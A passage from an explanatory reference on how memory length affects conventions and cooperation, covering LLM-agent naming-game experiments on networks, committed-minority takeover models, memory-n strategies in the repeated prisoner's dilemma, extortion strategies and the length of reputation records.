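But the reply doesn't rule out training data as the source of the agents' responses. A model could have learned both the copying rule and its preference for certain names during training, and the two could then interact to produce the population's behaviour. Flint and colleagues themselves suggest that individual biases may reflect patterns in training data, later training and the wording of the prompt.

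How far the memory results generalise depends on where these responses come from. The response table shows what an agent does with a given record, but not whether it would do the same in an unfamiliar task or if it knew that its partners kept changing. The prompt describes a single opponent, which may have encouraged agents to rely on the latest interaction. Telling them that each entry came from a different member of a population could make them use the whole record instead, which would lengthen their effective memory without changing M.

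## How networks change the effect of memory

Most of the populations described so far were well mixed, so each agent's record was a fair sample of what everyone was doing. In a network, agents meet only their neighbours, so a longer record gives an agent a more precise picture of its own neighbourhood, which may follow a different convention from the rest of the population.

### An experiment with 16 agents

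Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested memory and network structure together. They placed 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight fixed networks and gave them a memory length of M = 2, 5 or 10. They ran each of the 24 combinations 18 times, for 432 runs in total. In each round, one randomly chosen pair of neighbours played the naming game with ten letters. A run lasted 1,600 rounds, or about 200 interactions per agent. In 2,000 first choices made with no record of past rounds, the model chose all ten letters about equally often.

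Every agent had exactly three neighbours, but the pattern of links differed between networks. In the four networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralised, an agent's neighbours were seldom neighbours of each other, and any agent could reach any other in a few steps. The other four, which they call centralised, consisted of tightly linked groups joined by a few bridges. "Clustered" is a better description of these four, because no agent was a hub.

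The researchers used three measures:

- **Pairwise success** is the share of interactions in the last 50 rounds in which both agents chose the same letter.
- **Surviving conventions** are the different letters that agents chose during those 50 rounds.
- **Settling time** is the round after which the number of letters in use never again exceeds the run's own final level by more than half a convention.

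A population can settle quickly and have high pairwise success while still being divided. Each network had 24 links. If two groups used different letters and only two links joined them, the other 22 links would connect agents who agreed, so pairwise success would be 92%.

| Network | Window M | Pairwise success | Settling time in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 5 | 91.5% | 482 |
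| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 5 | 90.6% | 284 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks and sped it up in clustered ones, but it left more conventions in use in both. Clustered networks also kept more conventions than decentralised ones. With M = 10, clustered populations stopped changing after about 24 interactions per agent because their groups had settled on different letters rather than all agreeing on one. M = 2 was the best of the three memory windows for producing a single shared convention in both kinds of network, even though it took the longest to settle in clustered ones.

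The evidence that longer memory speeds up agreement in clustered networks is much stronger than the evidence that it slows agreement in decentralised ones. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert allowed a margin of one convention instead of half a convention, settling times in clustered networks still fell steeply, from 424 rounds at M = 2 to 93 at M = 5 and 70 at M = 10. In decentralised networks the times became 303, 210 and 322 rounds, so M = 5 was fastest and the difference between M = 2 and M = 10 almost disappeared. The fall in pairwise success, which doesn't depend on this margin, is stronger evidence that long memory hindered agreement in decentralised networks.

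The count of surviving conventions is also a rough measure, because a letter chosen only once in the last 50 rounds adds as much to it as a letter used by a whole group.

### Why local conventions survive

A simple calculation shows how memory can keep two groups apart. Consider an agent on the border of a group that uses A. Two of its neighbours belong to that group, and the third belongs to a group that uses B. If all three keep to their letters, a third of the agent's observations are B. An agent that follows the majority of its window, with a coin flip for ties, then chooses B this often:

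| Window M | Chance that the border agent chooses B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | almost never |

Each time the border agent chooses B, it exposes its own group to the other convention. Longer memory makes such exposure rarer in both groups. With very long memory, both conventions can last indefinitely if every agent has most of its neighbours in its own group.

This would also explain why clustered networks settled so slowly at M = 2. Border agents kept bringing in the other group's letter, so the groups kept changing. The settling times fit this account. The populations came within one convention of their final level after 424 rounds but took 926 to come within half a convention, so for more than half of the 926 rounds they had at most one extra convention still in use.

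Agents that connect groups do worse than their neighbours. In the example, the border agent can match at most two of its three neighbours while the groups disagree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured each agent's betweenness, roughly the share of shortest routes between other agents that pass through it. Within a network, an agent whose betweenness was 0.1 higher had a success rate about 5 percentage points lower at M = 2 and about 7 points lower at M = 5 and M = 10. Agents with higher betweenness had lower success rates in all eight networks.

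Agents whose neighbours were also linked to each other did better, and this advantage grew with memory length. A long memory therefore helps agents inside a group but hinders those that connect one group to another.

Passaro and colleagues isolated the effect of keeping the same neighbours. They held memory at M = 5 and compared fixed networks with networks in which they reshuffled all links before every interaction, without changing how many links each agent had. Reshuffling made agreement faster in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, and slower in only three. The median reduction in time to agreement was 14%, but it was 45% for the ten combinations that had taken longest. Fixed neighbourhoods therefore sustain local agreements that delay agreement across the whole network.

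However, all 42 combinations reached general agreement in every run, even with 100,000 agents. These networks had random links, so they had few of the tight groups in which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found the most fragmentation. Agents also chose between two words instead of ten letters. The runs could last far longer too, so some of the disagreement in the 16-agent decentralised networks might have disappeared with more time.

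Local agreement can also help a population settle when it otherwise never would. Large, well-mixed populations of Llama 3.1 agents kept using both "young" and "old". Every run ended with one word when each agent had four fixed neighbours, but none did when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links.

### How the agents chose

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple rules, fictitious play and reinforcement learning. Fictitious play, limited here to the memory window, amounts to choosing the letter that partners have used most in the last M interactions. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses the letter that has earned it the most points per use.

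The rules differ most clearly after repeated failure. Suppose an agent has chosen A twice and both partners chose B. Fictitious play favours B. Under reinforcement learning, the failures only count against A, and B ranks no higher than the eight other untried letters because none of them has earned anything.

Fictitious play assigned higher probabilities to the agents' actual choices at every memory length, with the largest advantage at M = 2. This supports using majority rules as an approximation of these agents' behavior. The researchers also showed 240 of the agents' records to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94%. They didn't run whole populations of either model, and the experiments with committed minorities showed that small differences in individual responses can lead to very different collective outcomes.

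### Why did M = 2 work so well?

Agents with M = 2 reached 99.6% pairwise success in decentralised networks, which is hard to reconcile with plain majority counting. If they broke each tie with a coin flip, common letters would have no advantage over rare ones, as in the growth-rate calculation.

Chance is one possible explanation. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) showed how chance can produce agreement among language-model agents without any reward or preference. An agent that is undecided between several labels still has to send one. The listener treats that label as evidence and becomes more likely to repeat it, so an arbitrary choice can spread. In experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the total number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. Chance therefore has a much stronger effect in a group of 16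 than in a large population.

Chance is probably not the whole explanation for the agreement in the decentralised populations, which settled in 419 rounds. By this reference's own calculation, 16 agents with M = 2 would take about 1,000 rounds to agree by chance if they started with ten equally common letters, flipped coins for ties and could all meet each other. Limiting each agent to three neighbours should slow agreement further.

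Something else must then have given common letters an advantage. The agents' records listed their own choices and whether each interaction had succeeded, as well as their partners' choices. Suppose an agent chose A twice, and its partners chose A and then B. The partners' choices are tied, but A makes up three of the four letters on record and is the only one that has earned points. If the agent stays with A in such cases, common letters gain an advantage because they are more likely to have produced a match. Copying the most recent partner after a tie would not have this effect, because it is the same as having M = 1, which also gives common letters no advantage.

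We don't know whether Gemini agents do this. Llama 3.1 did the opposite in tests reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, usually switching to the latest partner's letter after a success followed by a failure. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's main accuracy score doesn't show whether Gemini agents do, because it counts a prediction as correct when the agent picks any of the tied letters. Past success could still influence the agents even though reinforcement learning fits their behavior poorly, since they could generally follow their partners and use success only to break ties.

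If the advantage of M = 2 came largely from chance, it should shrink in larger deployments, since ten times as many agents would need about a hundred times as many interactions. If it came from agents breaking ties in favour of letters that have worked, it could persist. Repeating the experiment with larger groups, and with records that list only the partners' letters, would distinguish between these explanations.

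### Minorities that move around a network

Shymanski and colleagues studied how a committed minority overturns a convention in a network. Ordinary agents follow the majority of what they have seen among all their neighbours in the current step and the previous M steps. The committed agents start evenly spread, and at each step each one swaps places with an ordinary neighbour with probability m.

The networks were square grids and small-world networks, in which agents on a ring are linked to those near them, except that a tenth of the links go to random agents instead. The researchers tested 432 configurations, combining six levels of mobility, three memory lengths (0, 5 and 10), three time limits, four population sizes and the two kinds of network. For each configuration, they ran 50 simulations with different shares of committed agents and estimated the share needed for half the population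 to show the new behaviour.

This critical mass rose roughly with the logarithm of M, so each doubling of a long window added about the same amount. Memory still seemed to matter much less than mobility. Rank correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise or fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rank correlation with the critical mass was 0.15 for memory, −0.69 for mobility and −0.53 for the time limit.

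These correlations depend on the values the researchers tested. Some of the minorities they tested never moved, and most of the effect of mobility came from the difference between not moving and moving a little. In simulations with M = 5 and a limit of 200 steps, stationary minorities needed 28% to 40% of the population, depending on the network, while minorities that moved with probability 0.1 needed 12% to 18%. Memory never exceeded ten steps in the 432 configurations, so a correlation of 0.15 doesn't show that a window of hundreds of steps would have little effect.

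A committed agent that stays put can influence only the same few neighbours. An ordinary agent with four neighbours has no reason to switch until at least three of them show B, and an evenly spread committed minority rarely has three of its members next to the same ordinary agent. Committed agents that move eventually come together by chance. Once they have converted a few ordinary agents, the converts help to persuade others.

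The longer an agent's memory, the longer such an encounter has to last before the agent switches. If its record holds only A and three of its four neighbours now show B, it switches after one step when M = 0, after five when M = 5 and after eight when M = 10. If the three neighbours are committed agents that each move with probability 0.1 per step, the chance that they all stay long enough is 28% for five steps and 11% for eight. Longer memory therefore makes each encounter less likely to succeed, but encounters continue as long as the minority keeps moving.

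For a stationary minority, the update rule implies that memory affects how long the process takes but not its final outcome. Everyone except the committed agents starts with A, and nobody makes errors, so B can only spread. If more than half of an agent's neighbours show B permanently, B will eventually dominate its record, however long the window is. If B never reaches more than half of its neighbours, the agent never switches, even with M = 0.

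In Centola and colleagues' well-mixed model, agents observe one random partner at a time. Longer memory can change the outcome there because fewer agents see mostly B by chance. In Shymanski and colleagues' model, agents see all their neighbours at every step, so there is no such chance variation for longer memory to reduce. Whether longer memory blocks a minority or only delays it can therefore depend on how agents gather evidence.

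The simulations may also understate the delay, because agents started with A as their behaviour but with an empty record. An agent that started next to three committed agents would switch after one step even with M = 10. In a population with an old convention, the same agent's record would be full of A.

### How long a takeover takes

Shymanski and colleagues also fitted an equation for the time until everyone showed the minority's behaviour, using more than 350,000 runs with 225 agents. With C for the committed share and d for the average number of neighbours, the fitted time in steps is

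$$T = 1 + 7.39\; C^{-1.52}\;\ln(M+5.33)\;\frac{(m+0.074)^{19.11}}{(m+0.069)^{18.95}}\left(\frac{d}{d_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The 1 ensures that a takeover takes at least one step, and 7.39 sets the overall scale. The other factors represent the four things that the researchers varied:

- **Size of the minority.** Doubling C divides this factor by about 2.9. As C approaches zero, the time becomes infinite.
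- **Memory.** The logarithm means that extra memory lengthens the takeover by less and less. Adding 5.33 keeps the factor positive when M = 0.
- **Mobility.** The fraction falls quickly as m rises from zero and then levels off. The large exponents have no separate meaning, because they almost cancel out.
- **Number of neighbours.** Here d_min is just under 2, the average for agents arranged in a line. The exponent γ determines whether extra neighbours speed up the takeover or slow it down.

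The exponent is

$$\gamma = -2.44 + 11.75\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.32-C}{0.022}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{M-148.14}{108.64}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ varies smoothly between 0 and 1. When the minority is well above 32%, the first σ term is near 0 and γ is close to −2.44, so doubling the number of neighbours makes the takeover about five times as fast. With a small minority and a long memory, both σ terms are near 1 and γ is positive. Extra neighbours then slow the takeover, because they mostly add old behaviour to agents' memories.

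In a population of 225 agents with four neighbours each and M = 5, a minority of 20% that moves with probability 0.1 has a calculated takeover time of about 268 steps. The calculation uses factors of about 11.5 for size, 2.34 for memory, 1.31 for mobility and 1.02 for neighbours. The table compares this case with others.

| Committed share | Window M | Predicted steps to complete takeover |
|---|---|---|
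| 20% | 0 | 181 |
| 20% | 5 | 268 |
| 20% | 10 | 334 |
| 10% | 5 | 774 |

In the table, increasing memory from zero to ten steps nearly doubles the time the minority needs to win, while halving the minority's size nearly triples it. Longer memory can therefore seem to protect a norm when it only delays the change. If an observer stopped after 200 steps, a 20% minority would appear strong enough at M = 0 and too weak at M = 5, although it would eventually win in both cases. This is why the critical mass in these simulations rises with memory and falls when the minority has more time.

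The equation explains 91% of the variation in takeover times, with a typical error of 57 steps, so it is better for comparing conditions than for exact forecasts. It also predicts a finite takeover time for every minority, however small, although a stationary minority's takeover can stall permanently when no remaining agent has enough converted neighbours. For example, it predicts about 500 steps for a stationary minority of 20% with M = 5.

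This study does not test whether language-model agents, which may rely mainly on their latest interactions, would respond in the same way. Neither it nor Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's study includes sanctions. An agent that fears punishment might keep to the old convention even after most of its record favours the new one, in which case memory alone would not determine the delay.

### Where the minority is placed

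A minority can reach more of a network by moving around or by starting in well-connected positions. Passaro and colleagues tested the effect of starting position with language-model responses and M = 5, on a network of 10,000 agents in which a few had many more links than the rest. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they occupied the least-connected positions.

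Even with random placement, a well-mixed test can overstate how robust a convention is. For GPT-4o populations that had settled on their favoured word, the median critical mass fell from 16.6% when all agents could meet to 12.2% when each had four neighbours. It fell from 28.8% to 12.8% for Phi-4 but rose from 23.7% to 30.7% for Llama 3.1.

These differences are large compared with the likely effect of memory. In the well-mixed majority model, lengthening the window from 5 to 100 observations raises the critical mass from 16.5% to about 39%, a little more than double. Moving the committed agents from the best-connected positions to random ones raised the critical mass about sixfold with no change in memory. A long window is therefore weak protection if an attacker can take over the network's hubs.

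## Memory length in theories of reciprocity and reputation

Norms of cooperation, unlike conventions, last only if somebody remembers defections and responds to them. Remembering defections can also prolong retaliation after a mistake, so the effect of memory depends on the rule players follow.

### Strategies that use the last M rounds

Suppose the same two players meet again and again. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, since either player may cooperate (C) or defect (D). A player who remembers one round needs an instruction for each outcome, which gives 2⁴ = 16 deterministic strategies. Two rounds can unfold in 16 ways, so a player who remembers both has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strategies to choose from. In general, the number is

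$$2^{4^{M}},$$

or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for M = 3. Researchers call these memory-n strategies, where n is the memory window M. A strategy can also give a probability of cooperating after each history instead of a fixed move.

Most of the results below use a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma called the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. The version in the first section is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus one point for each player in every round.

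### What one mistake can do

The best-known strategy with M = 1 is tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The table compares it with four other rules. In each row, both players use the same rule and cooperate until the first player defects by mistake in round 1. The first player's move comes first in each pair.

| Rule | M | Cooperates if | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
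| Tit-for-tat | 1 | the partner cooperated last round | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2 | the partner cooperated at least once in two rounds | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| Two-tits-for-tat | 2 | the partner cooperated in both rounds | DC | CD | DD | DD | DD |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | both players made the same move last round | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |
| All-or-none | 2 | both players made the same move in each of two rounds | DC | DD | DD | CC | CC |

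When both players use tit-for-tat, a single mistake makes them take turns retaliating until one of them makes another mistake, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. In the long run they cooperate only half the time, however rare mistakes are.

A second remembered round can solve this problem or make it worse. Players who use tit-for-two-tats never retaliate for an isolated mistake. Players who use two-tits-for-tat also remember two rounds, but they defect if the other player defected in either one, so a single mistake leads to mutual defection that lasts until several more mistakes happen to restore cooperation.

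A partner can exploit the forgiving rule, tit-for-two-tats, by defecting every other round, which never triggers retaliation. With the payoffs from the first section, this partner earns 3 and 2 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, while the forgiving player averages 1. If both had always cooperated, each would have earned 2 per round.

Forgiveness doesn't require a longer memory, though. Generous tit-for-tat has M = 1 and cooperates after a defection with a probability of up to 1 − c/b, which is one half when b/c = 2. At that probability, a mistake leads to one retaliatory defection on average before cooperation resumes. If 1% of moves are mistakes, two such players cooperate about 98% of the time.

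### Longer punishment and its price

In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) required a good strategy with longer memory to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, punish a partner's defection for k rounds, and then restore cooperation. They proved that every strategy meeting these requirements is equivalent to an all-or-none rule, in which players cooperate only if they all matched each other's moves in each of the last k rounds. Win-stay lose-shift is this rule with k = 1.

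Players can punish for at most as many rounds as they remember, so take k = M. A player who defects against an all-or-none partner saves c once. Both then defect for M rounds, and the first defector loses b − c in each. Defecting doesn't pay if M(b − c) is at least c, which means

$$\frac{b}{c} \ge \frac{M+1}{M}.$$

Longer memory therefore makes cooperation stable even when cooperating creates little benefit. But the players also punish mistakes. Two all-or-none players always intend the same move, and they intend to cooperate only if their moves have matched in all of the last M rounds. If each move is a mistake with probability e, their moves differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so they intend to cooperate in a share (1 − 2e(1 − e))^M of rounds. The last two columns, calculated for this reference, show how often they actually cooperate.

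| Window M | Smallest b/c that deters defection | Cooperation, 1% mistakes | Cooperation, 5% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 97% | 86% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 93% | 72% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 81% | 38% |

The thresholds assume that mistakes are extremely rare. At a 1% error rate, Hilbe and colleagues found slightly higher thresholds of 2.04 for win-stay lose-shift and 1.53 for the two-round rule. They also checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies with M = 2 at this error rate. Only 11 were cooperative and stable, and each was equivalent to one of these two rules or to a version of win-stay lose-shift with delayed punishment.

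### When longer memory helps cooperation evolve

A stable strategy might never arise, so Hilbe and colleagues also simulated evolution. Their populations had 100 players who initially always defected. One player at a time tried a randomly generated strategy, which either spread to everyone or died out. Strategies that earned more were more likely to spread. Each run tested ten million new strategies, and players made mistakes in 0.1% of moves.

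When agents remembered two rounds (M = 2), cooperation rose sharply once the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) exceeded 1.5. When they remembered only one (M = 1), it rose more gradually and became substantial only above 2. Remembering a second round therefore helped most when the benefit of cooperation was modest. Above a ratio of 2, win-stay lose-shift can already sustain full cooperation with one round of memory.

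Generous tit-for-tat can deter persistent defectors at the same ratios as all-or-none, with a memory of only one round. If players forgive with probability 1/(k + 1), a persistent defector faces k rounds of retaliation on average for each round in which it exploits its partner. But players who always cooperate do as well as the generous players around them, so they can spread by chance, and defectors then exploit them. All-or-none players resist this because after mistakenly defecting once against an unconditional cooperator, they keep defecting and profit from it.

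In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) modeled a game in which each contribution to a shared pool cost the player C and produced a benefit B, which the group divided equally. For each memory length, they estimated what share of randomly drawn cooperative strategies could resist every non-cooperative invader, and did the same for strategies of mutual defection.

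In two-player games, longer memory increased the share of resistant cooperative strategies relative to resistant defecting ones. Players with more memory can punish rare deviations more effectively. This helps cooperators more than defectors, because defectors punish a rare cooperator by defecting, which they were already doing.

They then let memory length evolve in populations of ten, starting from M = 1 with B = 1.2 and C = 1. When agents played in pairs, memory lengthened and cooperators replaced defectors. When all ten played as one group, memory reached only M = 2 over 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common. In pairs, an intermediate memory length evolved even when extra memory carried a substantial cost.

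These payoffs help explain why memory was useful in pairs. A contributor in a pair gets back half of the benefit, or 0.6, so contributing has a net cost of 0.4 and gives the other player 0.6. The ratio b/c is therefore 1.5. At that ratio, the all-or-none rule with M = 2 just becomes stable, while win-stay lose-shift is not stable.

In a group of ten, a contributor gets back only 0.12, so the net cost rises to 0.88. Punishment also becomes less effective when the whole population plays as one group. Strategies spread by earning more than others, but if everyone defects in response to one defector, the punishers' payoffs fall by as much as the defector's. When the population contains many separate groups, cooperators elsewhere keep earning more than the defector's group.

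### Milder punishment over more rounds

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied players who react only to their partner's moves. They looked for what they call partner strategies, which never defect first and against which nobody can earn more than by cooperating fully. If a player only counts the partner's defections, and the record contains k of them, the strategy qualifies when the probability of cooperating is 1 for k = 0 and otherwise at most

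$$1-\frac{k}{M}\cdot\frac{c}{b}.$$

When b/c = 2, a player with M = 1 may cooperate up to half the time after a defection. With M = 10, each remembered defection need only lower the probability of cooperation by five percentage points. Each defection stays on record for M rounds and lowers the defector's expected payoff by b × c/(Mb) = c/M per round. The total penalty is therefore c for every M, which exactly cancels what the defector saved by not cooperating. Longer memory spreads the same penalty over more rounds, so one mistake does less immediate damage.

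The condition for M = 2 also explains why tit-for-two-tats fails. The probability of cooperating after one defection in two rounds, averaged over the two possible orders, must not exceed 1 − c/(2b). This limit is 75% when b/c = 2, but a tit-for-two-tats player always cooperates after only one defection in two rounds.

One round of memory is enough for a partner strategy in any donation game, but longer memory still helped in the evolutionary simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, where cooperation increased as M rose from one to three. The gain was much smaller when players tracked only the number of defections and not their order. Hilbe and colleagues likewise found little benefit from longer memory when players remembered only counts. The strategies in Stewart and Plotkin's model also use counts, yet longer memory helped there. The low benefit of cooperation in their simulations may account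 for some of the difference.

### When longer memory does not help

In most of these simulations, everyone has the same memory. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, instead paired players who remembered both moves from the last round with players who remembered only their partner's. Each player repeatedly tried random new strategies and tended to keep those that paid more. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the average payoffs were as follows, with the first player's payoff first:

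| | Other remembers both moves | Other remembers one move |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers both moves | 0.135, 0.135 | 0.091, 0.142 |
| Remembers one move | 0.142, 0.091 | 0.114, 0.114 |

The choice of memory is a prisoner's dilemma here. Each player does better with less memory, whatever the other player has, but both would earn more if both remembered more. Schmid and colleagues explain that when cooperation is costly, players with fewer strategies to explore discover defection sooner. The result concerns players who learn by trial and error, and the extra memory is of the player's own last move, not of earlier rounds.

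Longer memory can also make agents slow to notice that a partner has stopped reciprocating. *Effect of direct reciprocity and network structure on continuing prosperity* (2017) describes simulated users of a social networking service who post articles and comment on each other's. Agents treated another user as a reciprocal partner if that user had returned their comments within a certain number of rounds. In two of the settings tested, lengthening this memory reduced cooperation. One explanation the paper offers is that agents kept spending effort on comments to partners who no longer responded.

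Memory also affects how players judge which strategies are worth copying. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, compared players who judged strategies by their average payoffs with players who used only the last round's payoff. With average payoffs, cooperation reached 52% at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 and 98% at a ratio of 10. With only the last payoff, it reached 37% and 51%. When only the last payoff counts, defectors can look successful after one lucky round, so cooperation survives only among players who forgive less than half of defections. Remembering two or three payoffs removed most of the gap.

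### Exploitation by a single opponent

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player who remembers only the last round can take most of the gains from cooperation, and that a longer memory gives the other player no advantage.

Their examples use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. An extortioner chooses its four probabilities of cooperating so that the players' long-run average payoffs, s_X for the extortioner and s_Y for the other player, must satisfy

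$$s_X-P=\chi\,(s_Y-P).$$

With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points above mutual defection for every point that the other player gains. One way to achieve this is to cooperate with the following probabilities:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

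If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner still defects in four out of 11 rounds. Other responses change how much both players earn but not the three-to-one ratio.

| Other player's behaviour | Extortioner's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Uses tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

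A player who only adjusts its behaviour to earn more will therefore learn to cooperate fully, which gives the extortioner its highest payoff. Refusing to cooperate lowers both players' payoffs. Refusal can work if the extortioner notices and lowers its demands, but not if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

Remembering more rounds doesn't help the victim, because the extortioner's next move depends only on the last outcome. Older events can therefore affect the payoffs only through the victim's own choices. Suppose that, after mutual cooperation, a victim who remembers 1,000 rounds cooperates 80% of the time if the earlier history was of one kind and 20% if it was of another, and that the two kinds are equally common. A victim with M = 1 who cooperates half the time after mutual cooperation would earn the same. Averaging this way for all four outcomes turns any long-memory strategy into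 one that uses only the last round and gives both players the same long-run payoffs.

The result requires the players to repeat the same game indefinitely, with the same moves and payoffs, and to care about their long-run average payoffs. It also requires the opponent's strategy to depend only on the last round. A player can benefit from remembering five rounds if the opponent reacts to the last five.

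The equivalent short-memory strategy also depends on the opponent, and a player may not know which opponent it faces. In *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Zhu and Lin (2025) proved a related result for players who discount future payoffs. If a player knows its opponents' strategies, it needs no more memory than the opponent with the longest memory. But if the opponent could be one of several types, there may be no fixed memory length that is enough for the best response, because early behaviour can reveal the type and a player with a short memory may forget it.

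A player can also use longer memory to avoid exploitation without giving up cooperation. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) studies "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate fully with themselves and never let an opponent earn more than they do. No such strategy exists with M = 1. This doesn't contradict Press and Dyson, because preventing an opponent from earning more doesn't necessarily raise a player's own payoff. Against the extortioner above, a friendly rival would have to hold both players' payoffs down to 1.

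Extortion also works less well as a general strategy than against a single compliant victim. If two extortioners meet, each demands more than the other gets, and both demands can be met only if both earn the mutual-defection payoff of 1. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) reports that extortion is evolutionarily unstable and that generosity is more stable than strict tit-for-tat when players make mistakes.

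### Public records of finite length

People who rarely meet again can't reciprocate with the same partner, but they can rely on what others have observed. In the simulations in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2018), tit-for-tat dominated when agents remembered every partner's last move. When they sometimes forgot, tit-for-tat gave way to a strategy of indirect reciprocity, in which agents also respond to how others have been treated.

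Now suppose that a seller meets a new buyer in every period and that a public record covers the last K periods. The seller earns v from an honest sale and an extra gain g from cheating. If buyers refuse anyone with a breach on record, one breach costs K periods of profit. A patient seller, who values future profit as much as present profit, therefore cheats when

$$g > Kv.$$

If g = 4 and v = 1, cheating gains 4 and costs 3 when K = 3. A seller who cheats whenever buyers allow it earns 5 in one period and nothing in the next three, an average of 1.25 per period, compared with 1 from honesty. When K = 5, the same seller earns 5 every six periods, an average of 0.83, which is less than honesty earns.

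Deterring less patient sellers requires a longer record. If a seller values each period's profit 10% less than the previous period's, five lost periods are worth about 3.7 today, so cheating pays even with K = 5. Six lost periods are worth 4.2, which is enough to deter cheating. If the seller discounts by 25% per period, even permanent exclusion costs only 3, so no record is long enough.

A longer record also punishes honest sellers for longer when a delivery fails by accident. If 5% of sales go wrong and buyers can't tell why, a record of five periods keeps an honest seller out of the market 20% of the time, and a record of 20 periods keeps the seller out half the time.

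### Why a fuller record is not always better

The calculation assumes that buyers will refuse a seller with a breach on record. *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) showed that this threat can stop being credible when buyers see exactly when the breach happened.

With g = 4, v = 1 and K = 5 as before, a seller in the last period of exclusion will have a clean record next period if it behaves honestly now. Cheating again would bring five more periods of exclusion, so the seller has good reason to be honest, and a buyer can profit by dealing with it. But if buyers do this, exclusion lasts only four periods. The seller then loses 4 from a breach, exactly what it gains, so exclusion no longer deters cheating. Starting with K = 6 doesn't help, because buyers have reason to forgive first in the sixth period and then in the fifth.

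To solve this, Bhaskar and Thomas propose making the record less precise. If buyers see only whether a seller has cheated in the last five periods, they can't distinguish sellers who are almost clear of their record, and would be honest, from those who cheated recently. The recent cheaters would lose little by cheating again because they face exclusion anyway. A seller in the first period of exclusion, for example, would gain 4 by cheating and lose just one extra period of profit. Trusting any seller with a record is therefore too risky, so exclusion holds for the full five periods.

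Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, model a market where new buyers see only the last few periods of a seller's record. Buyers who can see a breach know that the seller is an opportunist, yet they gradually trust the seller more as the record improves, because the seller benefits from rebuilding a clean record. Liu and Skrzypacz call this growing trust a "reputation bubble". Later buyers no longer see the breach and can't tell the opportunist from an honest seller, so they bear the risk that the seller will cheat again. A short record therefore allows repeated cycles of good behaviour and exploitation, even though buyers understand what is happening.

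Lengthening the record can create a different loophole if buyers look only at the share of breaches. Suppose they refuse anyone who cheated in at least a fifth of the recorded periods. With K = 5, a single breach is enough to exclude a seller. With K = 20, a seller can cheat every seventh period and never have more than three breaches (15%) on record. Buyers never refuse this seller, who earns almost 1.6 per period, compared with 1 from honesty. Excluding sellers after a single breach would close this loophole but would also punish them more heavily for accidental breaches.

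Old records can also prevent buyers from discovering that a seller has changed. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, in *Memory and Markets*, modelled sellers whose quality changes over time. A bad rating may describe a seller who has since improved, but buyers won't find out if they all avoid that seller. When average quality is low, unlimited records always cause trade to break down, while deleting them appropriately can keep the market going.

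Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo found that the best policy keeps negative records for a long but limited time and positive records only briefly. Eventually deleting a negative record gives the seller another chance. When a positive record is deleted, a seller who is probably still good rejoins the unrated group, which makes buyers more willing to try unrated sellers. Their model concerns sellers' quality, not their temptation to cheat, so the same retention periods need not be best for deterring breaches.

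## Experiments on memory length and cooperation

The effect of memory on cooperation depends on the rule players follow, so researchers have run experiments to see how people and language models behave. In most of these experiments, cooperation was highest when players could see only one or two past rounds.

### An experiment with people

Researchers can't easily control how much a person remembers. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead controlled how much of their shared history two players could see. They put 368 students into 46 groups of eight. In each round, every student played the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the first section, against a random, anonymous member of their group. The screen showed what the two had done in their last M meetings, with M fixed at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 for the whole session.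 Students couldn't tell who their partner was, so they couldn't use their own memories of that person and had only this record to go on. Over 150 rounds, each pair met about 21 times.

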